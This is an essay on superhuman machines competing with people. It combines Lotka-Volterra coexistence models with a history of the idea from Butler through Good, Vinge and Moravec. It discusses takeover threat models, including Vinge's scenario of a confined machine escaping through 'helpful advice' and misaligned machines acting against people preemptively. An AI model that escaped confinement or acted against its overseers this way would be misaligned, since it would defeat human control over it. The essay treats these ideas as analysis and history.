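# Superhuman machines in competition with people: the scenario behind the singularity, and what would make it harmful or stable

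## What it means for machines to compete with people

The idea that machines might become people's rivals is older than the computer. Samuel Butler raised it in an 1863 letter, "Darwin among the Machines", and economists were still publishing formal models of it in November 2026. In the modern scenario, machines become far more intelligent than people, run their own affairs, and want some of the things people need: paid work, energy, materials, land and control. Some authors expect this to ruin people. Others think people and machines could coexist indefinitely, and a few expect each to do better because the other exists.

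A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine". An *intelligence explosion* is a run of improvements in which machines design better machines, each generation faster than the last. The *singularity* is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which earlier models of human affairs no longer hold. A superintelligence could arrive after decades of steady engineering, without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could stall before it got very far. None of these definitions implies that machines and people would compete.

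### Three claims

The scenario leads to competition only if three claims are true: machines will far exceed human intelligence, they will act on their own behalf, and they will want things people also need. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

Intelligence alone would not make a machine compete with people. A machine might be able to solve any problem in medicine or engineering but do nothing until somebody asked it a question. The firm that owned it could use it to ruin every rival firm and put a great many people out of work, but the competition would still be among people.

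Machines can act on their own account to different degrees. The economist Anton Korinek counts a computer system as an agent if it behaves autonomously, senses its surroundings and other agents, acts on its surroundings, and pursues goals, according to the Darden School of Business in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. A program that trades shares probably meets this definition. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, had in mind more capable systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little human oversight, and thought these might spread across the economy in the coming decade. A year later, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, as Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

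Neither description specifies who keeps the proceeds. The trading program's profit goes to its owner. A machine competes in the full sense once its gains go into its own upkeep and growth, and something close to this can happen while people still control the spending. Korinek's example, as reported by the Darden School of Business, is the big technology firms, which spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018 alone. People decided to spend that money, but it went to maintaining and improving machines.

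In the third claim, machines can "want" something without craving it or even planning to get it. Lo and Zhao write about AI lineages, which are families of systems that share weights, training or infrastructure. These lineages compete for computing power, capital and attention because the versions that attract more of them become more common. A lineage like that could use up what people need without having any attitude to people. The needs of people and machines also overlap less directly than the claim suggests. As Korinek puts it, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". But a field can hold wheat or solar panels, and the river that irrigates the wheat can also cool servers.

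### What people could lose

People and machines could compete for paid work and customers, for physical resources, and for control. What counts as harm differs between them.

In the market for work, harm means loss of income. A machine that does a translator's job at a tenth of the price harms the translator even if it takes nothing else. Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because their relative costs differ. Korinek accepts the principle, but in *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview by the Washington think tank AEI, he pointed out that an exchange can benefit both sides and still pay less than the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can live. Competition for work is therefore stable if people's incomes,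 whether from wages, rents, dividends or public payments, stay above that level and recover after a shock. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that under plausible conditions taxes could compensate the losers even if machines came to dominate labour.

In the competition for physical resources, harm means losing access to necessities such as food, water, warmth, and somewhere to live. Most people buy these, so access is tied to income, but one can change without the other. A farmer who owns her land and eats her own crops can survive losing every customer, while a clerk whose salary hasn't changed can go hungry if machines bid up the price of land and energy and food prices rise as a result. This competition is stable if people's access to necessities stays above the minimum as machines multiply, and if a bad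 harvest or a power shortage does not start a self-sustaining decline.

In the contest for control, harm means losing decisions over laws, over what gets built, and over whether to switch a machine off. Unlike in the other two contests, people might lose all of this and remain perfectly comfortable. How bad that would be depends partly on values. It would at least be risky, because whoever controls the rules also sets the terms of the other two contests, and property rights protect people only while somebody enforces them. Competition for control is stable if people can still contest and reverse decisions, and if a small loss of influence does not make the next loss larger. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, makes reversibility one of the conditions of a lasting relationship. In Chakraborty's simulations, both too little and too much governance led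 to failures, including domination, lock-in with little benefit, and stunted development.

*Stable coexistence* is a state in which both people and machines persist and small disturbances do not eliminate either. Such a state is not necessarily good, since a world with half as many people, each living on half the income, could be very stable.

### The simplest model of two competitors

Ecologists have a standard way of working out when two competitors can both persist. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed the equations in 1925 and 1926, as Dawson (2017) recounts in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*. With people as population 1 and machines as population 2, they read:

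dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2) / K1)

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (1 − (N2 + a21 × N1) / K2)

N1 is the number of people and N2 is the number of machines. dN1/dt and dN2/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. The growth rates r1 and r2 measure how fast each population would multiply if it had plenty of room. The carrying capacities K1 and K2 are the largest numbers of people and machines, respectively, that the world could support if the other population were absent.

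The remaining parameters are the competition coefficients, a12 and a21. The first measures how much one machine hinders the growth of the human population, compared with one additional person. If a12 were 2, each machine would hinder that growth as much as two more people would. If it were one half, two machines would hinder it as much as one more person would, as LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains for species in general. The second coefficient, a21, measures how much one person hinders the growth of the machine population, compared with one additional machine.

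To find out whether both can last, suppose that machines have filled the world up to K2 and only a handful of people remain. Each machine weighs as much as a12 people, so together the machines take up a12 × K2 of the room that people could use. The survivors can increase only if this is less than K1. Now turn the situation around, with people at K1 and a handful of machines, and the same reasoning applies. Both populations persist if

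a12 < K1/K2 and a21 < K2/K1.

For stable coexistence, each side must be able to grow from low numbers while the other is at its full population. Ecologists call this mutual invasibility. The growth rate of the rare population is its invasion growth rate. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* explains that if this rate is negative, a population that has become rare will keep declining to extinction. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, show that mutual invasibility is enough for stable coexistence in a much wider class of models than these two equations.

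The growth rates r1 and r2 do not appear in the condition, so in this model, how fast machines copy themselves does not determine whether there is room for people once machines reach their limit. Faster copying brings machines to that limit sooner.

### A worked example

If people have a carrying capacity of 10 and machines have one of 100, the condition requires a12 to be below 0.1 and a21 to be below 10. The units are arbitrary, so 10 could stand for ten billion people.

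Suppose first that a12 is 0.05 and a21 is 0.5, so twenty machines crowd people as much as one more person would. Both populations persist, and the numbers settle at about 5.1 people and 97.4 machines. These figures come from setting both growth rates to zero, which gives N1 = (K1 − a12 × K2) / (1 − a12 × a21) = 5 / 0.975 and N2 = 95 / 0.975. Even in this stable case, competition cuts the number of people by about half, while barely reducing the number of machines.

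If a12 rises to 0.2 and everything else stays the same, five machines compete with people as much as one additional person would. A hundred machines then have the effect of twenty people in a world with room for ten, and the human population falls to zero, whatever its starting size. This happens because there are so many machines, even though each one still does only a fifth as much harm to people as another person does. People can survive a very abundant rival only if its needs overlap very little with theirs.

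By the same arithmetic, people can disappear when the machines' carrying capacity (K2) grows, even if each machine takes only what it took before. The capacity might grow because the machines learn to build better power plants. With a12 back at 0.05, people settle at about 2.6 when K2 is 150 and disappear when it reaches 200.

The condition depends on carrying capacities as well as competition coefficients, so the common textbook summary, that each species must limit itself more than it limits the other, can mislead. Dynamics of Living Systems' *Interacting Species*, a set of course notes, gives a version of this summary, while LibreTexts warns against it. In the example, a12 is 0.2 and a21 is 0.5. Both coefficients are below 1, so by that measure each side limits itself more than it limits its rival, but people still die out because the carrying capacities are so unequal.

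If a12 is above 0.1 and a21 is above 10, neither side can grow from low numbers against the other, and the outcome depends on their starting numbers. People who were already numerous could keep machines from getting established. But if machines became dominant, a small group of surviving people could not grow back.

Chance can also end a coexistence that is stable according to the equations. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, studied how random births and deaths can eliminate one of two populations, and how this depends on how much their niches overlap. This randomness should hardly matter for billions of people, but it could matter a good deal if only a small number remained.

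### Exclusion, overlap and mutual benefit

*Competitive exclusion* occurs when one population eliminates another by using the same limited resource more effectively. Georgii Gause gave the classic demonstration in 1934 with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. When two species depended on identical resources, one always displaced the other. Cui and colleagues state the general rule that the number of consumers that can stably coexist is at most the number of resources they compete for. Apparent exceptions are fairly common in nature. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many kinds of plankton live together on what look like the same few resources, and the question started decades of research. Gause's experiments therefore don't establish that one of any two competitors must be eliminated.

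How strongly machines compete with people depends on which resources both need. In one of the models that Cui and colleagues analyse, the competition coefficient is a sum over resources. For each resource, the model multiplies how much the first population needs it by how much the second uses it up. The product counts for more if the resource is rich in energy or abundant, and for less if it renews itself quickly. For people and machines, a12 would therefore vary with what the machines use. A data centre on desert land with its own solar panels would add less to it than one that drew on a city's water and power. The history of life offers some encouragement. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that bacteria did not vanish when animals and plants evolved, and that some found new places to live inside the animals.

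The coefficients can also be negative. *Mutualism* is a relation in which each of two populations does better because the other exists, as with flowers and bees, and the textbook chapter *Direct competition and mutualism* describes it using the same equations with the signs reversed. If a12 is −0.05 and a21 is −0.5 in the example, people settle at about 15.4 and machines at about 107.7, both above what they could reach alone. If the two benefits are strong enough, both populations in the model grow without limit. No real population can do this, so the benefit has to level off somewhere.

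Machines might depend on people for repairs and electricity without doing anything for them in return, so Lo and Zhao treat dependence, helpful behaviour and the survival of both sides as separate questions.

### What the equations leave out

The model assumes that resources are limited, that carrying capacities and competition coefficients are constant, and that crowding has a linear effect, according to lecture slides from the University of Northern British Columbia. The assumption of constant capacities and coefficients is the hardest to accept for machines, since a superintelligence would presumably spend much of its effort changing its own carrying capacity, and might change people's as well. Even in ordinary ecology, according to Cui and colleagues, the coefficients can shift with the mix of species present when resources arrive from outside at a steady rate. Sunlight seems to be such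 a resource.

The equations also leave out trade, law and ownership. A person in the model can only take up room, whereas a real person can sell something to a machine or its owner and buy food with the proceeds. Laws could set aside land and power for people or cap the number of machines. Ownership may matter most in the near term. If people own the machines, more machines mean more income for at least some people, so it is wrong to treat machines as rivals of their owners, though perhaps not of everybody else.

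Populations in the model grow until crowding stops them, but agents that can plan might stop sooner. Aligned machines, which act for people's benefit, could limit their own numbers. Misaligned machines, which give people's welfare little or no weight, might still keep a bargain if they expected to gain from doing so. They might also foresee that people could one day get in their way, and act against them long before resources ran short.

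## 1863 to 1965: successors that still need us

More than sixty years before Lotka and Volterra published their equations, Samuel Butler described people and machines as needing each other. Butler had left England for New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter on what Darwin's theory might mean for machines, signed "Cellarius".

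### How people breed their successors

Butler begins *Darwin Among the Machines* with how fast machines had developed. They had gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. He wanted to know where this would end.

He first argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thought they might one day drive clocks to extinction. His example of a rudimentary organ was the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, which was all that remained of a broad, flat foot that had once kept the hot pipe from marking the table. He thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because people select faster than nature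 does.

This step doesn't require machines to want anything, or people to want a successor. For example, a mine owner buys the better of two pumps just to drain the mine.

In the second step, people select for machines that can run themselves. Butler wrote that people were giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day, and that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to the human race. People do this for commercial reasons, since an engine that holds its own speed saves the wages of the man who would otherwise watch it. Butler expected that over the ages machines would surpass people in both power and self-control.

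People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler wrote that people would survive and even improve, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state".

### Why the machines would be kind

Butler was optimistic because he expected machines to go on needing people to build, fuel and repair them, and to scrap dead ones for parts. He compared this with people's reliance on animals. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, a terrible number of people would die, and he thought machines would be as badly off or worse if people disappeared. People look after their livestock because they need it, so machines could be expected to look after people.

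Machines certainly needed people in 1863, but it is less clear that needing a creature leads to treating it well. Butler noted that machines could not eat people as people eat sheep, which removes the worst part of the comparison, but he also claimed that meat-eating had made animals happier on balance. A farmer needs a flock but can do without any particular sheep, and keeps only as many as he can use. Working horses, Butler's own example, largely disappeared from streets and farms once engines could do their work.

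In the two-population model, Butler's argument makes a21 negative, because more people allow more machines. It doesn't determine a12, the effect of machines on people. If machines needed ten million mechanics and miners, that dependence would give them a reason to keep that many people alive, but not more.

Machines' dependence on people also has to affect what the machines do. This could happen through foresight, if machines understand that they would suffer from harming people, or through the selection that Butler had already described. While people choose which machines to build, few will buy one that injures its owner, whether or not it understands anything. Selection seems more reliable, but it protects the buyer more than anyone else, and people also buy machines meant to harm others, such as weapons. Economists formally tested Butler's argument in 2026.

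### The exception

Butler himself limited the argument, writing that machines depend on people for the survival of their kind only until they develop reproductive organs "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive". This contradicts his claim a few lines earlier that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands". The later statement is better supported, because Butler explains that people's own interest in machine reproduction would bring it about. Machines were already helping to make machines in 1863, and he joked that nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He thought machine reproduction was very remote.

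Machines' dependence on people protects people, yet people keep paying to reduce it. A factory owner who installs a machine to make machine parts saves on labour and would not notice the small loss of human leverage over machines. His competitors have the same reason to install one.

But reproduction is only one of the services on Butler's list. Machines that could build copies of themselves but could not mine coal would still need miners. The protection would disappear completely only if machines took over all the services, from supplying fuel and materials to making repairs.

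### The call to destroy every machine

After arguing that people would be comfortable under the machines, Butler ends by demanding "war to the death" against them. He wants people to destroy every machine and return to humanity's primeval condition. If this is impossible, he says, the harm has already happened, because people have raised a race of beings that they cannot destroy and have accepted their own bondage.

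Butler's reply is clever but a little too convenient, because he wins whichever answer people give. Being unable to give something up does not show that it rules you. People could not give up wheat without mass starvation either, yet nobody supposes that wheat governs them. To show servitude, Butler would need evidence that machines' needs, rather than people's, decide what people do. He offers some by pointing to the growing number of men who spent their lives tending machinery, but those men worked for employers who took the profits.

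His test does identify an important way people can lose control. People who would starve without a machine can no longer choose to switch it off and live without it, even if the machine is no cleverer than before. Butler used people's usefulness to machines as a reason for hope, but here the same mutual dependence makes it impossible for people to leave.

### What *Erewhon* added

Butler returned to the subject several times. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), he treated machines as extra limbs that people had added to their bodies, rather than as a rival species. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship," he wrote. On this view, a better machine makes a more capable person, and people have no separate population to compete with.

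Butler put both views into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator reaches an unknown country whose people have carried out the war on machines that Butler called for in 1863, destroying all those invented after a certain date. According to Sci Phi Journal, the narrator's watch gets him into trouble, and he may face trial for bringing machinery back. To understand the ban, he studies an old Erewhonian text, "The Book of the Machines", which fills three chapters of the novel.

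The most important addition in "The Book of the Machines" is its reply to the obvious objection to the letter, that no machine gives birth to another like itself. It replies that many living things also need help to reproduce. Flowers need bees, and in an ant colony only some of the ants breed. It compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and points out that machines already make most machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as collective reproduction by groups of different machines.

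This means the exception in the letter no longer requires any single machine to copy itself. It would be enough for all the mines, foundries, power stations and workshops together to keep going without people. This could happen gradually, so there might be no moment when anyone could see that machines had stopped needing people.

*Erewhon* also has a less friendly account of how people and machines evolve together. Machines prosper by preying on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", so people work hard to make machines breed better and better. Machines also make strong and weak people equally capable, so selection for strength and health fades, and the human body might become "purely rudimentary", like the knob on the pipe. People could therefore decline without any shortage of food or fuel, and without any machine harming them.

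### How far Butler was joking

Some reviewers took the chapters on machines as mockery of Darwin. Butler was embarrassed and wrote to Darwin to deny it, in a letter that the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In *Erewhon* he had meant to show how easily a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition plausible. He said his real target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity that Bishop Joseph Butler had published in 1736, and that he had hidden this partly because the book already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear.

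This is direct evidence, but Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, so he had good reason to play the idea down. Later readers have disagreed about his intentions. According to an online commentary that shares the letter's title, *Darwin Among the Machines*, the historian Lewis Mumford thought readers should take only the closing call for destruction with a grain of salt.

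Butler's later account suggests that he came to take at least part of the joke seriously. In a preface to a later edition of *Erewhon*, he explained that his second newspaper article, which looked at machines from a different point of view, eventually led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he believed "to be quite sound". He probably did not expect steam engines to take over the world, but he kept finding the joke hard to refute. The strength of the dependence argument rests on whether machines need people and whether that need affects what they do, not on how seriously Butler took it.

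### Machines without keepers

Other Victorians imagined machines that would need much less help from people. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, gave a Cambridge discussion club a paper called "Ye Machine". His imaginary machine could learn, and might also make others like itself with slight variations. Those that "supply themselves most easily with fuel" would last longest, so natural selection would operate without anyone choosing among them. There would be no buyers to reject harmful machines, as there are in Butler's account. Marshall still thought selection might give such machines the ability to cooperate, and even sympathy and moral character.

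George Eliot was gloomier. In a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Unskilled workers lose their jobs first and skilled ones later, people waste away, and the planet ends up full of unconscious machines. Butler suspected Eliot of copying *Erewhon*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, it is quite possible that Eliot arrived at the idea independently.

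By 1951 there were electronic computers, and the mathematician Alan Turing took up the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He also thought that once machines began to think, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Butler's machines, by contrast, improve because people keep choosing better ones. Turing concluded that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes.

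*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from 1951, in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Butler hoped that machines would be kind to people because they needed people, whereas Turing's switch would let people force machines to obey. The switch works only if the machines have no other source of power and people can manage without the machines for a while. Turing thought people would feel "greatly humbled" even if it did work.

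The word "singularity" entered the discussion in the same decade. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann* a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could not continue as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The remark is second-hand and does not mention superhuman machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind.

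### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good supplied the missing mechanism in 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how people might get there. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could probably build one equal to a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

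The best-known version comes from 1965. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
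5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also had to show that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it could be made ultraintelligent for perhaps twice the cost. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 paper, and in 1965 he thought one would more likely than not exist by the end of the century, but both dates were too early.

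The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also requires that each improvement not make the next one too much harder. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and successive generations add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 200. If each generation is instead 10 per cent better than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. He knew there might be a limit, and in 1962 he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise. He merely thought it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling.

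### Docility

The last step relies on the machine's docility, whereas Butler relied on its dependence on people. Dependence could restrain a machine whatever its aims, because it comes from the machine's circumstances. A docile machine is disposed to cooperate, and would do so even if it could run its own mines and power stations. A machine without docility might be dangerous long before it could run either. Good had made a similar point in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

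The intelligence explosion makes machines less dependent on people, because the machines design their own successors. That does not by itself replace people in mining, building or repair, so the machines could still need them for some time.

Relying on the machine's docility has its own difficulties. People would have to learn from the machine how to control it, so it must already be cooperative before they know how to make it so. They would also need a way to check advice from an adviser far cleverer than they are. Good's proviso covers only the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its docility, the chance that the seventieth was still docile would be about one half.

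Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but when he tried to estimate its value, he said that even the sign was uncertain. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for a machine that gave humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Alternatively, the human race might become "redundant". By 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good was proposing an association to deal with the dangers. Vinge later objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

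### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge also credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule" for when people can no longer make machines obey: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution is uncertain, since Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find the source.

Among equals, people often benefit from following the ordinary Golden Rule. A person who helps a neighbour with the harvest may need the neighbour's help next year. Under Good's rule, the creature that receives the kindness is too weak to return it. If people treat dogs well, any return would have to come from a superintelligence that received nothing from them. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

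A small calculation locates the difficulty. Let c be the cost of being kind to those below you, and v the value to you of kindness from above. Let p be the chance that a superior ever has power over you, and q the amount by which your own kindness raises the chance of being treated kindly if that happens. For someone who cares only about the payoff, kindness is worth it if

p × q × v > c.

Anyone who accepted Good's forecast would think p fairly high, and v could be enormous. But q is more doubtful, because a superintelligence has no obvious reason to reward people for how they treated dogs unless it expects a still higher power to judge it by the same rule. An agent certain of being at the top has nothing to gain from following the rule. Agents one level down can work this out, so they have nothing to gain either, and the same reasoning applies to every level below them. The rule could survive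 among self-interested agents if none could be sure of being at the top, but each would still have to believe that the others followed it.

Vinge suggested a more modest use for the rule. If people managed to follow it, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is in this universe. It would be evidence about how powerful minds behave, even if it gave no machine a reason to be kind. Butler had offered some evidence of this sort in 1863, when he wrote that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness", though he was not a neutral observer, since he was farming sheep at the time.

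## 1988 to 2000: machines that outbid people for energy, matter and space

Vinge brought up Good's rule about kindness only after arguing that people could neither prevent superhuman machines nor confine them. He gave his paper in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio, where the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University also spoke. Vinge worried mainly about control, while Moravec focused more on money and later described how machines could ruin people without attacking anyone or breaking a law, by outbidding them for energy, matter and space.

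### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly superhuman* mind works like a human mind but much faster. A *strongly superhuman* mind is better in kind, in ways he found hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity.

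Vinge's argument against confinement needed only the weak kind. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by keeping them behind physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoners was about half a minute for the masters. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

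The thought experiment assumes that the machine wants to escape, as a prisoner would, but it might not. It also assumes that the masters follow advice they can't check. They could ask only for answers that are easy to verify, such as the factors of a very large number, and ignore everything else. That would make escape much harder, but the masters would lose most of what a superhuman adviser could offer.

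Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that rivalry among people would then favour the more dangerous kind. He objected to bans for the same reason, arguing that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country forbidding it only hands them to somebody else.

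As in Butler's account, the pressure comes from buyers, but Butler's buyers had a reason to reject a machine that might hurt them. Whether Vinge's buyers have the same reason depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose safety rules cost a firm £10 million a year in lost output, and a machine without them has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £5 billion of damage. The expected damage is £50 million a year, so a firm that had to pay for all of it would keep the rules. If the firm paid only a tenth, because of bankruptcy law or its distance from the victims, its expected cost would be £5 million and it would drop them. Courts can change how much of the damage a company pays for, but they have much less power over a government in an arms race.

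### What might become of people

Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a human brain. Hardware would then stop improving before a singularity could occur. People would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

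Vinge thought the singularity could lead to physical extinction, but that this might not be the most frightening possibility. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have plenty of uses for human-level ones, perhaps as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be quite human, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. Such minds could last a very long time, which would be a kind of stable coexistence if they still counted as people.

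He also described a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He thought the most people could ask for was to become their own successors. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might seem to be in charge.

That hope led him to *intelligence amplification*, which means making people more capable by joining them to computers and networks. He thought this would be easier than building a mind from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced people. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, interfaces that people could use away from a desk, and software in which the user and the program guided each other. He thought the internet was advancing faster than the other approaches he listed and might lead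 to the singularity first. He also cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who regarded mutualism as the great driving force in evolution.

Amplification would make the superhuman party partly human, but it would not end the competition. A person with the best equipment could still outbid a neighbour who had none, and one of Vinge's informal reviewers warned of "a rather sinister elite". Vinge had hoped to show that this route was clearly safer, but admitted that he couldn't. Millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind designed from scratch might be gentler. He still recommended amplification, mostly because it gave people more options.

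Vinge's forecast has aged fairly well so far. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in March 2023. But he knew that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and at the end of 2026 the later date is still four years away. He said it would count against his forecast if hardware performance levelled off in the early 2000s because people could not automate hardware design. Processor clock speeds did stall in that decade, but total computing power kept growing as engineers ran more processors side by side.

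### How competition prices people out

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Human culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, which he called a "genetic takeover". Butler's hopeful argument, which relies on machines depending on people, would stop applying at roughly this point.

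In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile would appear between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reasoned like people between 2030 and 2040. By the end of the decade he was more cautious. In *Rise of the Robots*, he conceded that robotics had failed to live up to earlier predictions, and he expected machines to begin rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

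He describes what would follow most clearly in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998), in a passage that Bill Joy quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In a completely free market, he writes, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push the price of all three "beyond human reach". People who could not afford the necessities of life would die out.

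The process begins with ordinary automation, as companies replace their workers one group at a time until machines do everything from research to sales. A company that gets more out of a hectare or a kilowatt-hour than its rivals can pay more for it, and the rivals must match the offer or shrink. The price rises towards what the best machine can earn from the resource, and a person who needs the same hectare for food has to pay that price too.

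Suppose a family can afford up to £5,000 a year to rent the field that feeds it. A company wants to cover the field with solar panels to power its machines, but they would earn only £2,000 a year from the electricity, so the family keeps the field. If the machines' earnings from the same sunlight grow by 20 per cent a year, they pass £5,000 in the sixth year, and the landlord rents the field to the company instead. The family loses the field even though nobody has tried to harm it and its income hasn't fallen. If the family owned the field, it could refuse the company's offer.

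In a market, machines can hurt people before the machines have used up a resource, because their bidding raises the price for everyone who buys it, including people whose own supply they have not touched.

The 1993 essay had described what looks like the opposite problem. Robots in farms and factories would produce goods but buy none of the services that most people would by then be selling to one another. Money would pile up in the automated industries, and prices would collapse. In what Moravec called "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could buy. Both accounts can be right, because automation lowers the cost of labour while competition raises the cost of raw inputs. Bread would become cheaper if wages made up most of its cost, and more expensive if land and energy did. Either way, people without an income from capital or the state would be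 in trouble. Economists had begun to model the effect on wages by the time *Robot* appeared.

### Would machines compete with one another?

Moravec's argument depends on rivalry among machines, and other speakers at the Ohio symposium questioned it. In a panel discussion transcribed in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the moderator asked what purpose machines would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec replied that they would compete with each other. When Vinge remarked that Moravec hadn't said "with us", Moravec answered that "we are out of the game".

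Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, saw no reason for the machines to compete. He argued that large corporations already had so many ties that few were purely rivals, and that computers had no drive to reproduce. He suspected that the machines would all cooperate and stagnate unless people programmed them to do otherwise. Moravec granted that restraint might suit everyone in a closed market, but argued that once a frontier opened, a company that spread faster than the others would come to dominate, whatever most of them preferred. This required only some variation, which random numbers could provide. Vinge added that the first successful robots would probably come from makers with a motive to make them competitive.

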